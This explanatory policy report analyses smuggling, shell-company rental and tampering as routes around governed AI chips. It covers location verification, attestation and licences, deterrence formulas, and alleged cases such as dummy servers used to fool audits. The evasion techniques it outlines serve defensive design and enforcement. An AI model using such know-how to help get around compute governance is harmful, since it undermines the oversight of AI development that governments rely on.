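# Detection risk in comparing smuggling, shell-company rental and chip tampering as routes to ungoverned AI compute

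## Governed chips and three ways around them

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic used to train and run large AI models. Governments have come to treat them as a point of control over AI because the most capable models need tens of thousands of them working together, and only a handful of firms design and make the best ones. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but export rules apply at the moment of sale. Once a chip is abroad, neither the exporter nor the US Commerce Department has had a reliable way to know who holds it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

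Ungoverned compute is AI computing power used outside the limits of a law, licence or agreement. One proposed remedy is the governed chip, an AI chip with a built-in mechanism that reports on or limits its location or use. An actor who wants ungoverned compute can smuggle chips, rent them through a shell company (a firm that exists mainly on paper and conceals who is behind it), or tamper with chips it already holds. Whoever designs or mandates a governed chip therefore has to decide how hard to make tampering, knowing that smuggling and rental remain possible.

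### The mechanisms, and which of them are in use

Location verification establishes where a chip is, or at least where it is not. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs its reply with a private key unique to it, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the challenge cannot have come from more than about 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers together can narrow the region. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that slowing the replies need not help a chip's owner, because a regulator can assume that a chip is in a forbidden location unless its replies rule that out. The scheme depends on the owner being unable to read or copy the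 private key. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty mechanisms, cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers.

In remote attestation, a chip produces a cryptographic report that proves its identity and the state of its software to someone elsewhere. In the version from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, a program on the host computer collects measurements from the chip, signed using certificates stored on the device. A remote service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that its measured configuration is as expected. It is weaker evidence about the chip's physical state. Ansari quotes a RAND report, which found that the security features of Nvidia's H100, designed for sharing cloud machines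 among customers, do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

An operating licence goes further and limits use. It is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the allowance runs out the chip slows down or stops until its operator obtains another licence. A regulator who learns that a chip has been diverted can withhold the next one. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence designed to prevent forgery and reuse, which carries the issuer's signature, a number that only counts upwards and the identity of the one chip it unlocks. Intel already sells some processor features in roughly this way, but for AI chips the idea is still at the design stage. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops working without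 regular authorisation. Ansari places this proposal among the mechanisms that still need research and development. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the think tank CNAS, estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough.

In late 2026, operators use a mixture of attestation and location checking, delivered through Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. In December 2025 Nvidia presented it as an optional, read-only monitoring service and said its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the software at "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool verifies the identity and location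 of chips for audits by the US export-control bureau, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

Nvidia's monitoring service supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so older Hopper chips, including the H100, are monitored without it. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre chips. By comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The service can report on chips but cannot switch them off. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would legally require location checks, had not yet been added to the annual defence bill as of mid-November, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*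 (Newsroom America, 2026).

### Smuggling, rental and tampering

Smuggling gives the customer physical possession of the chips, in a country or under an owner that the rules forbid. It typically starts with a lawful shipment to an approved buyer, followed by a complicated series of resales. In one reported case described in the CNAS working paper, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Such a scheme needs many participants, including a seller, a front company, shippers, and someone to house the chips at the destination, and some of them may not know its purpose. The true destination and user must stay hidden even after the deal is done, because the chips are still missing from the location listed in the paperwork.

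Smuggling also does not always produce ungoverned compute by itself. A chip with no governing mechanism is free of limits as soon as it arrives, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of such chips keeps growing while the mechanisms are under development. But if a chip must renew a licence, the smuggler may also have to tamper with it, and would then bear the cost and risk of both.

Rental gives the attacker no hardware, only access to someone else's for as long as the contract lasts. The chips stay in a data centre where the rules allow them to be, and they can pass every location check and attestation. At least one cloud provider has to take part, knowingly or not, along with the people who front the shell company. The attacker must hide the real customer's identity and sometimes the nature of the work. The provider's ordinary business records could expose the scheme, since they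 already cover the chip-hours a customer uses, the type of chip, how the chips are networked and the power they draw, as Ansari notes. However, according to the CNAS working paper, anyone can typically set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, whereas investigators can need years to expose one and add it to the US blacklist. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access now bears on this route too.

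Tampering means altering a chip, its board or its firmware so that its governing mechanism no longer works as intended. The attacker keeps the same chips, often in the same building, but without the limits. This route needs the fewest outsiders, because a firm that bought its chips lawfully needs engineers and equipment but no smuggler or landlord. For as long as the chip is in service, the attacker must hide the alteration from any inspector who opens the machine and from any remote check the chip must still pass. The cost per chip depends heavily on the kind of flaw. A firmware weakness, once found, may work on a whole fleet, but Ansari judges that physically editing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible, even for a state.

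### Why the cheapest other route sets the benchmark

Perfect security is not available, so a designer needs a standard for how hard circumvention should be. Ansari's standard is that circumvention should cost commercial and non-state attackers more than compliance. This works for a firm that could comply but would rather not, but less well for a buyer whom the law bars from having the chips, because compliance gets that buyer no compute. Such a buyer's realistic alternative to tampering is another form of evasion, and it will presumably choose whichever is cheapest.

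Suppose, with invented figures, that a given amount of ungoverned compute costs an attacker an extra $10,000 per chip by smuggling, $8,000 by rental and $5,000 by tampering. The attacker tampers. If hardening the chips raises the cost of tampering to $8,000, the attacker is indifferent between tampering and renting. Above $8,000 the attacker rents, so raising the cost to $50,000 has no more effect than raising it to $8,001. The $8,000 is the break-even tampering cost, the cost per chip at which tampering becomes as expensive as the cheapest other route.

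These sums leave out the risk of discovery, which can make the benchmark wrong. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell the idea of a covert adversary, who wants to cheat without being discovered. This adversary holds back when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. The same reasoning applies to choosing among the three routes. Each has an exposure cost, which is the expected loss from discovery, identification and punishment, and there is no reason to expect these costs to be equal.

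Suppose the exposure cost in the invented example is $9,000 for smuggling, $6,000 for rental and $1,000 for tampering. Rental is still the cheaper of the two alternatives to tampering, but now costs $14,000 in all. Tampering remains cheaper overall until its money cost reaches $13,000, so a designer who stopped at $8,000 has built a chip that is too easy to tamper with. Ignoring exposure can also lead a designer to make a chip harder to tamper with than necessary. If tampering is the conspicuous route, with an exposure cost of $10,000, the break-even figure drops to $4,000, and the existing chip, at $5,000, is already hard enough.

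### Resistance and evidence

A designer can raise either the attacker's financial cost or the risk of exposure. Tamper resistance covers features that make tampering expensive, slow or likely to destroy the chip, and it mainly raises the financial cost. Tamper evidence covers features that make tampering leave a mark that an inspector or a remote check can find. It raises the risk of exposure but may add little to the attacker's equipment costs. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or budget to defeat, a much stronger claim than resistance, which stops only some attackers.

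The distinction matters in practice because tamper evidence is useless unless someone checks for it. A seal that breaks visibly deters a data-centre owner who expects an inspection, but does little to deter one who has barred the inspectors. Tamper resistance still works when there are no inspections.

Some designs provide both. O'Gara and colleagues describe an enclosure whose tiny manufacturing irregularities generate a cryptographic key. Cutting into the enclosure changes the irregularities and destroys the key. If the chip needs that key to produce its attestation report, it will then fail its next remote check. However, AI chips run hot, so the enclosure has to let heat out without opening a way in, and even a low rate of false alarms becomes a nuisance in a cluster of thousands of chips. As chips grow more complex, their security features become harder to attack, but malicious changes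 also become harder to find.

### Three settings and three kinds of attacker

The tamper resistance and tamper evidence a chip needs depend on how much its holder wants to avoid discovery. *Secure, Governable Chips* defines three settings, and O'Gara and colleagues reproduce the definitions. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

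CNAS proposes to strengthen chips in stages, which seem to match the settings, though this pairing is a judgement. The first stage is an early operating licence, delivered by firmware update as an added precaution on exports already planned. That may be enough against an attacker who spends little and fears exposure. The next stage is tamper evidence, which CNAS thinks could suffice where occasional physical inspections are possible. This suits the covert setting, where the attacker wants secrecy and a lasting mark threatens it. In the open setting, a mark deters nobody, so the chip has to withstand the attack. That requires something close to tamper-proofing, which CNAS aims for in later generations of chips.

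Comparing the routes by cost alone is therefore about right in the open setting, where the attacker doesn't mind being detected on any route. It is most likely to mislead in the covert setting, where the attacker can afford several routes and has reason to choose the one least likely to be detected.

The settings describe conduct, but who the attacker is also matters, mainly because it affects what the attacker can do. Ansari's three tiers are a useful guide. A commercial firm looks mostly for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can in principle close. A well-funded non-state group operating from a permissive country can also physically attack selected chips. A state has specialised laboratories for taking chips apart, and could also try to corrupt the supply chain so that a whole production run leaves the factory compromised. For this purpose, a state-backed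 firm belongs with the state, since it may have access to the same laboratories and some protection from prosecution.

Whether an attacker tries to hide can depend on its circumstances. A state-backed firm that still depends on foreign suppliers has a great deal to lose from discovery and will probably act covertly, but it may stop hiding if those suppliers cut it off. Ansari advises settling for tamper evidence when dealing with states, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. This advice is sound for a state that wants to appear compliant, but if a state no longer cares about that, tamper evidence gives a warning without stopping the chips from running.

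## Adding detection, attribution and sanctions to the cost of a route

The invented example used a single assumed figure for each exposure cost. To estimate these costs, an analyst has to convert the chance of discovery and the size of the penalty into money.

The standard way to do this comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Suppose the offence brings in a sum Y, the probability of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad as losing a sum f. The offender's expected utility is then

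p × U(Y - f) + (1 - p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much a given sum is worth to the offender. Someone who is neutral about risk values a gamble at its average payout, and for that person the expression reduces to Y - pf. The term pf is the expected penalty, the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. A one-in-ten chance of a $100,000 fine therefore counts as a cost of $10,000. Becker converts prison into money too, by adding lost earnings to the value the offender places on lost freedom and consumption. The same sentence costs more to someone who could earn more outside.

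### From discovery to punishment

Becker's p is the probability that an offence ends in conviction. For chips, it helps to split p into the probabilities of discovery, of attribution given discovery, and of punishment given attribution. If these are 60%, 50% and 40%, the overall probability of punishment is 12%.

Multiplying the three together is enough if the attacker loses nothing until the final stage, but that is rarely so. The criminologist Daniel Nagin makes this point about ordinary crime in a chapter titled *Deterrence*: an arrest can cost people their standing with family and employers, whatever a court later decides. A company identified as a smuggler's customer may likewise lose its suppliers long before any trial. The sanction loss L, which is what the attacker loses on average once someone discovers the scheme, therefore has several parts:

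L = D + a × (A + s × F)

Here D is the loss that follows discovery even if nobody learns who was responsible, such as a deposit the attacker has to abandon. A is the loss from being identified, and F is the monetary value of the formal penalty. The probability of attribution is a, and the probability of punishment after attribution is s. With invented figures of $1,000 for D, $6,000 for A, $30,000 for F, 50% for a and 40% for s, L is $10,000.

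These amounts are all per chip, so a penalty on a whole operation must be divided by its number of chips. A $50 million fine is $50,000 per chip for an operation with 1,000 chips, but only $500 per chip for one with 100,000. Unless penalties grow with the size of the operation, they add the least to the cost per chip for the largest buyers.

### The cost of a chip-year

The probability of discovery depends on how long the attacker has to stay hidden. A rental might last months and a smuggled chip several years, so a fair comparison needs a common unit, most naturally the chip-year (the use of one chip for one year).

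Let h be the discovery rate, the chance per year that someone discovers a route that is still hidden. If h is constant, the chance of the route staying hidden for t years is exp(-ht). At a rate of 0.25 per year, a route has a 78% chance of staying hidden for one year and a 37% chance of staying hidden for four. Over a service life of T years, the chance of discovery is 1 - exp(-hT).

The average time in hiding follows from this. Discoveries occur at a rate of h for each year spent hidden, so the chance of discovery must equal h multiplied by the average number of hidden years. Dividing by h gives that average:

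(1 - exp(-hT)) / h

Now suppose the attacker pays an up-front cost M per chip and discovery ends the chip's use, because someone seizes it or cuts off a licence it needs. The attacker pays M for certain and L with probability 1 - exp(-hT), so the expected cost is M + (1 - exp(-hT))L. Dividing this by the average time in use gives the cost per chip-year:

hM / (1 - exp(-hT)) + hL

The first term is the up-front cost spread over the chip's working life, which discovery may cut short. When h is very small, this term approaches M/T, the yearly cost of a chip that lasts its full life. The second term is the expected sanction for each year of use.

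If the chip keeps running after discovery, the expected cost is the same but the attacker gets the full T years. The cost per chip-year is then

[M + (1 - exp(-hT))L] / T

When chips are smuggled into a country whose government does not want to seize them, foreign investigators may know where the chips are and punish the people who shipped them without stopping the chips from being used.

A rental has no large up-front cost. If the attacker pays a yearly price R for as long as the contract lasts, and discovery ends the contract, the average payment is R times the average duration. Dividing by that duration leaves

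R + hL

The length of a rental contract does not change how much detection adds to the cost of renting, because a tenant who is discovered loses future access that they have not yet paid for. The owner of a seized chip, by contrast, has already paid for the years of use they lose.

Each formula divides an average cost by an average duration, which gives the long-run cost for an attacker who replaces each lost chip and starts again on the same terms. Engineers use the same ratio to decide when to replace machine parts, as in *Mathematical Model to Determine Optimum Parts Replacement*, an appendix published by the US National Academies. Averaging each chip's yearly cost instead would not work, because a chip lost on its first day would have an enormous cost per year and would dominate the average.

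M should include the chip itself if discovery would mean losing it. A firm that tampers with a chip it bought lawfully risks losing both the chip and the money spent on tampering. Both losses belong in M and must not be counted again in L. A rental price usually covers electricity and similar running costs, so these have to be added to the figures for owned chips as a yearly sum.

The table shows how much the cost of a route depends on whether discovery ends use of the compute. It uses illustrative values of $20,000 for the up-front cost, four years for the service life and $10,000 for the sanction loss.

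| Discovery rate per year | Chance of discovery in four years | Average years of use if discovery ends it | Cost per chip-year if discovery ends use | Cost per chip-year if use continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.05 | 18% | 3.6 | $6,020 | $5,450 |
| 0.25 | 63% | 2.5 | $10,410 | $6,580 |
| 1 | 98% | 1.0 | $30,370 | $7,450 |

At low discovery rates, an attacker who loses the chip when discovered pays only slightly more per year than one who keeps it. At a rate of 1, the attacker who loses it pays about four times as much. If use continues after discovery, the annual cost cannot exceed (M + L)/T, or $7,500 here, however good detection becomes, but there is no such limit if discovery ends use.

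The attacker cannot recover M once it is paid, whether or not the chip stays in service. With a constant discovery rate h, the attacker will keep using the chip as long as a year of computing is worth more than hL, the expected yearly loss from discovery. Better detection can therefore deter a buyer who has yet to pay M without making an existing owner stop.

### Certainty and severity

A defender can try to raise these costs by increasing the discovery rate h or the sanction loss L. In the rental formula, doubling either has the same effect. For owned chips, which one raises the cost more depends on whether the attacker can keep using the chips after discovery. In the table row with a discovery rate of 0.25, if discovery ends use, doubling the sanction loss raises the cost from $10,410 to $12,910, while doubling the discovery rate raises it to $16,570 because the attacker also loses chips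 sooner. If use continues, doubling the sanction loss has the larger effect, raising the cost from $6,580 to $8,160, while doubling the discovery rate raises it to $7,160.

*Time and Punishment* (Davis, 1988) adds time to Becker's model of crime. In Davis's version, offending more often brings detection sooner, and a higher chance of getting caught tends to discourage offenders more than a similar rise in punishment does, whatever their attitude to risk. Becker's original model gives this result only for offenders who like risk. If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy in Becker's model is to catch very few of them and punish them very heavily, because police and courts cost money and a larger fine costs almost nothing.

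The evidence on ordinary crime does not favour that policy. Nagin's review for economists, *Deterrence* (2013), found that changes in police presence consistently deter crime, whereas lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of another 2013 review by Nagin, describes the certainty of being caught as a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment.

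Nagin narrows this claim in the later chapter cited above on arrest, noting that almost all the evidence for certainty concerns the chance of apprehension. Little evidence shows that making prison more likely after an arrest has the same effect. The research therefore supports raising the probability of discovery and attribution, but there is little evidence on whether raising the probability of punishment after attribution would also deter.

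Nagin relies particularly on five studies of imprisonment. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of a short jail term had a substantial effect on people who owed court fines. In California, arrests were about 20% lower among people who faced at least 25 years for a third serious offence, though the cost of such long sentences probably exceeded the benefit. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. The other two studies looked at young people reaching the age at which adult courts take over, and neither found convincing evidence of deterrence. In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, an earlier version of one of these two studies, Lee and McCrary (2009) estimated that offending in Florida dropped by about 2% at age 18, measured in log-odds. They calculated that making sentences 10% longer would reduce young people's offending by at most about 1.3%.

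In the trial with unpaid fines, people paid because jail was both likely and unpleasant, so the severity of a sanction matters as well as its certainty. An attacker who faced a high discovery rate but a sanction loss near zero would have little to fear beyond losing the chip.

It is unclear how well any of this applies to chips. Much of the evidence on policing concerns officers whose visible presence prevents crimes, and Nagin doubts that better investigation after a crime does much to raise the risk of arrest. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Smuggling through front companies and renting under a false identity are more like fraud than robbery.

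Research on companies is more relevant here, and less encouraging. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined 58 studies of corporate crime. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations of measures worked more consistently. These results give little support for relying on large fines alone, and they suggest that analysts should not assume a company will respond to a larger L as the formulas imply.

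### The covert adversary

The attacker in these formulas resembles the covert adversary mentioned earlier, which Aumann and Lindell introduced in 2007 in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. The paper concerns secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust one another compute a joint result, such as the outcome of an electronic auction, without revealing their private data. Existing protocols were designed for one of two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, while a malicious party may do anything. Protocols that protected against malicious parties were usually too slow for practical use. The covert adversary falls between the two, and Aumann and Lindell thought it a fair description of many companies and political actors.

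The deterrence factor, written ε, is the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. In the basic protocol, one party prepares an encrypted version of the computation. Because it might prepare a false one, it has to make two copies, and the other party picks one at random to open and check. A single false copy has an even chance of being opened, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, ε rises to 9/10. Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen (2009), in *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost*, accepted a factor of 1/4 in exchange for a protocol that needs roughly twice the resources of one with no protection against active cheating.

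The deterrence factor applies to an attempt to cheat, whereas h is a discovery rate per year. Over a service life of T years, the probability of discovery is 1 - exp(-hT). For a chip that lasts four years, a probability of 1/4 corresponds to a discovery rate of about 0.07 per year, 1/2 to about 0.17, and 9/10 to about 0.58.

The comparison has limits because, when the protocol detects cheating, every honest party learns which participant cheated. An inspector who finds an altered chip may still have to work out who altered it and on whose orders, so for chips ε is closer to the probability of discovery multiplied by the probability of attribution. Aumann and Lindell also require that honest parties almost never be falsely accused, since a real cheater could otherwise blame a technical fault. The owner of a chip whose tamper-evident seal sometimes breaks by accident could make the same excuse,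 so false alarms reduce deterrence even when the seal reveals every real attack.

Two of their definitions differ in whether a cheater can still obtain the other parties' secrets when they catch it. The weaker definition allows this, and the stronger one does not. The formulas for owned chips differ similarly, depending on whether the attacker keeps the computing power after discovery.

### Weak points of the model

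The constant discovery rate is the easiest assumption to relax. Smuggled chips may face the most risk in transit, and an annual inspection concentrates the risk on a single day. If the rate varies, the analyst can replace exp(-ht) with the estimated chance of remaining hidden at each date and add up those chances over the service life to get the average time in use.

The timing of discovery can change the cost a great deal if discovery ends use. In the table's example, with a 63% chance of discovery over four years, the cost is $10,410 per chip-year if the risk is spread evenly. It rises to about $17,900 if the whole 63% falls on the first day, and drops to $6,580 if it falls on the last day, the same as if use continued after discovery. When use does continue, the formula depends only on the total chance of discovery. In practice a later penalty weighs somewhat less, but the formulas don't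 reflect this because they leave out interest.

Risk neutrality is harder to defend. A 1% chance of losing $1 million and a 50% chance of losing $20,000 have the same expected cost, but the first is a stronger deterrent to a company that could not survive the larger loss, so hL understates the deterrent for that company. It overstates the deterrent for an attacker who likes risk, or for a shell company that owns too little to pay the full penalty. The chips in one operation are also likely to share a supplier, a front company or a technical flaw, so a single discovery may expose them all. If each chip's own risk stays the same, this doesn't change the average cost per chip, but it makes losing all the chips at once more likely.

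Attackers also act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review for a US defence research programme, cites a heavily publicised crackdown on drunken driving that reduced offences only until drivers realised that the chance of being caught was still low. Apel, in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, found that people know legal punishments imperfectly but respond to changes in enforcement, especially for conduct that concerns them personally. According to van Rooij, in *How to Punish a Corporation*, corporate offenders also often do not know how certain or severe punishment is and fail to notice major enforcement cases.

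An analyst may therefore need two values of h. The attacker's estimate predicts which route it will choose, and market prices can give some evidence of that estimate. The actual rate determines how long the route will stay hidden. If the attacker underestimates the risk of tampering, it may tamper even though the formula gives smuggling a lower cost at the actual rate.

Low risks may deter less than the formulas imply, since in the formulas every increase in h raises the cost. Tyler reports an estimate that risks below about 30% have little or no influence on behaviour. If that threshold applied to discovery over a chip's four-year life, any rate below about 0.09 per year would have little or no deterrent effect. The estimate comes from research on ordinary offenders, and a company with lawyers may well take a 10% risk seriously, but it is still a reason to distrust a result that depends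 on many small risks adding up. Tyler also notes that deterrence works better for economically motivated crimes such as burglary than for crimes committed in the heat of the moment, which supports using the model here.

Some attackers have no sanction to fear. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* has to withstand a state that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them. For such an attacker, L is zero or close to it. The rental formula then reduces to R, and the formula for chips that stay in use reduces to M/T, so detection adds nothing to either cost. Detection raises such a state's costs only if discovery ends use, because someone can take the chip away or stop it from running. In the table's example with a rate of 0.25, the cost without a sanction is then $7,910 per chip-year, compared with $5,000 if nobody ever finds the chip.

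## Estimating how visible smuggling networks are

There is more public evidence about smuggling than about rental or tampering. It includes prosecutions, customs seizures, trade statistics and several estimates of total volume. None of this evidence gives the discovery rate h directly, because prosecutors can only describe the schemes they find.

### Where outsiders can notice a shipment

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study by Harithas for the think tank CSIS, divides smuggling into four stages: initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, port exit and transshipment. Harithas identifies 11 tactics across these stages and suspects that evasion is more common than people assume, partly because smugglers combine tactics. Each stage involves people outside the scheme who might notice something wrong.

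The seller is usually the first to notice a smuggling network. In October 2023, three people allegedly used a company in Thailand as a front to order 750 servers from a Californian manufacturer for about $170 million. During a compliance review, one of them asked the manufacturer to add the other two to an email thread. The manufacturer replied that one of the new names belonged to a company based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai customer, and the sale fell through, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. The three allegedly tried again in April 2024 through a second Thai company and failed again. Prosecutors did not charge them until March 2026, so for two years the failed order had few consequences for them beyond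 the lost sale.

In a statement quoted in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia presented this case as proof that its due diligence works. According to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026), US officials have reportedly found gaps in that due diligence. Both claims could be true, because checks that stop careless buyers may still miss those with better paperwork.

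After the sale, warehouse and freight workers handle the goods. In a Houston investigation, workers at US warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that one defendant allegedly agreed to tell the people inspecting the goods not to mention China. Anyone who changes a label or receives such an instruction is a potential witness.

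Customs officers have a chance to intervene at each border. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June 2026 officers seized 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit, falsely declared as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a second seizure, of servers declared as electric components. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of US AI chips since 2025, and in November 2026 it said it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

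The risk of detection at customs grows with the number of consignments. If officers recognised 1% of illicit consignments (an invented figure), a network sending one a year would face a 1% annual risk, while a network sending 50 would have about a 40% chance of losing at least one. The discovery rate therefore depends on how a network operates as well as on how good customs officers are.

Once the chips reach China, sellers have less reason to hide, because selling them there is legal and they need customers. In 2024 two US newspapers each found dozens of distributors. Companies still advertise restricted chips on their websites and in catalogues, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (November 2026). These advertisements show that the trade exists but not necessarily who supplied the chips. Technical traces are also ambiguous. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell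 Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, but the developers may have used data centres abroad.

### Dummy servers and the Super Micro case

In the largest US case, a smuggling scheme allegedly continued despite repeated checks. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the US server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The broker has since pleaded guilty, and the co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The company is not a defendant, and its chief executive has said the three deceived it.

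The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, pretending they were for its own use. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

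As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. The defendants allegedly tried to lift the holds, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. These details come from the indictment, as summarised in Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*.

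The real servers had allegedly gone to China by the time of an audit in August 2025. The defendants are said to have used thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the compliance team, which recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Some of the replicas reappeared that December for a US Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed the broker and a colleague allegedly using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes.

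Prosecutors do not explain in their press release what first exposed the scheme. The sequence of events suggests that the size of the orders raised suspicion before any inspector recognised a fake. The company's holds came as purchases increased, and Commerce blocked shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used everything it bought. Comparing a customer's purchases with its floor space and electricity supply may therefore be a better check than counting boxes in a warehouse.

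Remote attestation would have made the alleged deception much harder because a replica has no private key. However, of the chips in this case, Nvidia's current service supports attestation only for the B200s.

### How much smuggling has come to light

The most detailed public estimate is *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Documented cases, including allegations by journalists and prosecutors, total nearly 300,000.

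Epoch estimated total smuggling in two ways. For the diversion estimate, it started with alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, discounted them for claims that may be false or exaggerated, and scaled them up to account for unreported smuggling. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles, with an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. It assumed that in 2024 there were 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain inputs, which gave medians of about 530,000 H100-equivalents for diversion and 700,000 for resale. It then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion.

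An earlier CNAS estimate put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at 140,000, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch estimates 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. Epoch based part of its resale method on the CNAS work, so the similarity of their 2024 estimates gives only limited support to either. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who also built on the CNAS figure, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years combined.

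Dividing 300,000 by 660,000 gives a documented share of about 45%. The share drops to 19% if the true total is 1.6 million. At the bottom of Epoch's range, the share slightly exceeds 100%, which is possible because some allegations may be wrong and some diverted chips may never have reached China.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the documented volume. Epoch attributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents to the Super Micro case and 111,000 to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's Megaspeed figure is based on this gap, and nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China. Without Megaspeed, the documented share is about 26%.

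Converting even a reliable share into a yearly discovery rate requires knowing how long smugglers had been at risk, because the share builds up over time. A share of 45% would imply a rate of about 0.60 per year if they had been at risk for one year on average, or 0.20 if the average was three years. The share is also measured in chips, while h applies to a scheme, so one very large case can raise the share without making a typical small smuggler any easier to find. Large orders seem to attract more attention. Epoch cites one worth $120 million that triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff.

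The calculation is also partly circular, because Epoch scaled up the known cases by assuming what share of diversion becomes known. It used a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. The 25% is lower than the 45% calculated above mainly because Epoch discounts the allegations before scaling them up. For example, it counts as little as half of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case and allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing. The 25% is probably the better starting point, but it is an assumption based partly on other crimes.

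### What trade records add

Customs statistics can be used to check for smuggling without relying on prosecutors or reporters. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch analysis from September 2026, describes the gap as consistent with smuggling. The gap makes sense if exporters have to deceive Malaysian customs but importers have little to fear from Chinese officials.

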